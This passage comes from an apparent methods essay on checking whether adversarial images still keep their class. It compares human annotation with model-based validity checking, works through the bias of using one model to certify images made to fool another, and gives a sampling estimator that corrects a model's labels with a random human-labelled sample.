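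*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) uses a CLIP score, which measures how closely an image matches a piece of text using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The score is a measure of similarity and doesn't establish whether the image has kept its class. It can also change when the meaning has stayed the same. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) tested such scores with changes like flipping a picture. In a check of 480 pairs, a majority of the three annotators accepted both versions for 97.3% of pairs, so the paper attributes systematic shifts in the scores to the metrics themselves.

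### One model checking another

Using a model to certify images that were built to fool another model is partly circular. Suppose 80% of an attack's fooling images really keep their class. A second model labels them, but the attack carries over and misleads it on 30% of the valid images, about as often as cAdv's images fooled classifiers they were not made for. If it also accepts 10% of the invalid images, the reported validity rate is

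$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.1=58\%.$$

A clean-image control would not reveal the problem. If the second model accepts 95% of clean images, correcting the measured 58% for that rate and for the 10% rate of wrong acceptances gives $(0.58-0.10)/(0.95-0.10)$, or 56%, still far below the true 80%. The control is more reliable with human labellers, because the attacker searched for images that mislead machines, not people.

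A checking model can also accept images it should reject. Image generators and vision-language models often learn from similar captioned pictures, so a confusion that makes the generator draw the wrong object might also lead the checking model to accept it. *VENOM* uses a classifier to filter out class names that the generator misunderstands, but this can also remove classes that the generator drew properly and the classifier could not recognise, so the remaining classes are chosen partly to suit the classifier.

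Filtering with a model can still be useful. In the earlier example of a generator that draws the wrong class 5% of the time, only 95 of the 570 fooling images were valid. A checking model that was right 95% of the time would keep about 90 valid images and 24 invalid ones, raising the validity rate from 17% to 79%. Using the same model to measure the validity of the images it kept would be a mistake, because the result would always be 100% once the filter had removed every image the model rejected. If an attacker kept searching until the checking model accepted an image, the final set would also contain more of that model's errors.

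Human judgment is hardest to avoid when the target is a vision-language model. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) alters the pictures in exercises so that students cannot get correct answers from such models. To check that the exercises still meant the same thing, three annotators compared all 300 altered pictures with their originals, without knowing which was which. They could answer "same", "unsure" or "different". Excluding the "unsure" answers, 97.8% were "same", so the share of all answers may be lower.

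### Combining the two

Models can reduce how many images people have to label. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a program to separate valid from invalid test images, using several image metrics and some human labels. It uses active learning, in which the program selects the images people label next. Using several metrics instead of one improved average accuracy by at least 5.4%, and active learning added another 7.5%. But images selected this way are not a random sample, so the share that people judge valid can't be used as the validity rate for the whole attack.

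A random sample can correct a model's bias. Let the model label all $N$ fooling images, with $g_i=1$ if it accepts image $i$ and 0 otherwise. Workers then label $n$ of them at random, with $h_j=1$ if their vote accepts image $j$. The estimated validity rate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-g_j).$$

If the model accepts 70% of all the images, and workers accept nine percentage points more than the model does on the sample they both labelled, the estimate is 79%. This estimate depends on the sample being random and the workers being reliable, but not on the model being right.

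How much labelling this saves depends on how closely the model agrees with people. With 200 human-labelled images and a validity rate near 80%, the workers' labels alone give a margin of error of about ±5.5 points. Adding a model that wrongly rejects 5% of the images would reduce the margin to about ±3, as if people had labelled more than 600. If the model wrongly rejected 15%, the margin would still be about ±5. Nobody appears to have published how often a current vision-language model disagrees with people about the class of unrestricted attack images, so researchers would have to measure this on their own sample.
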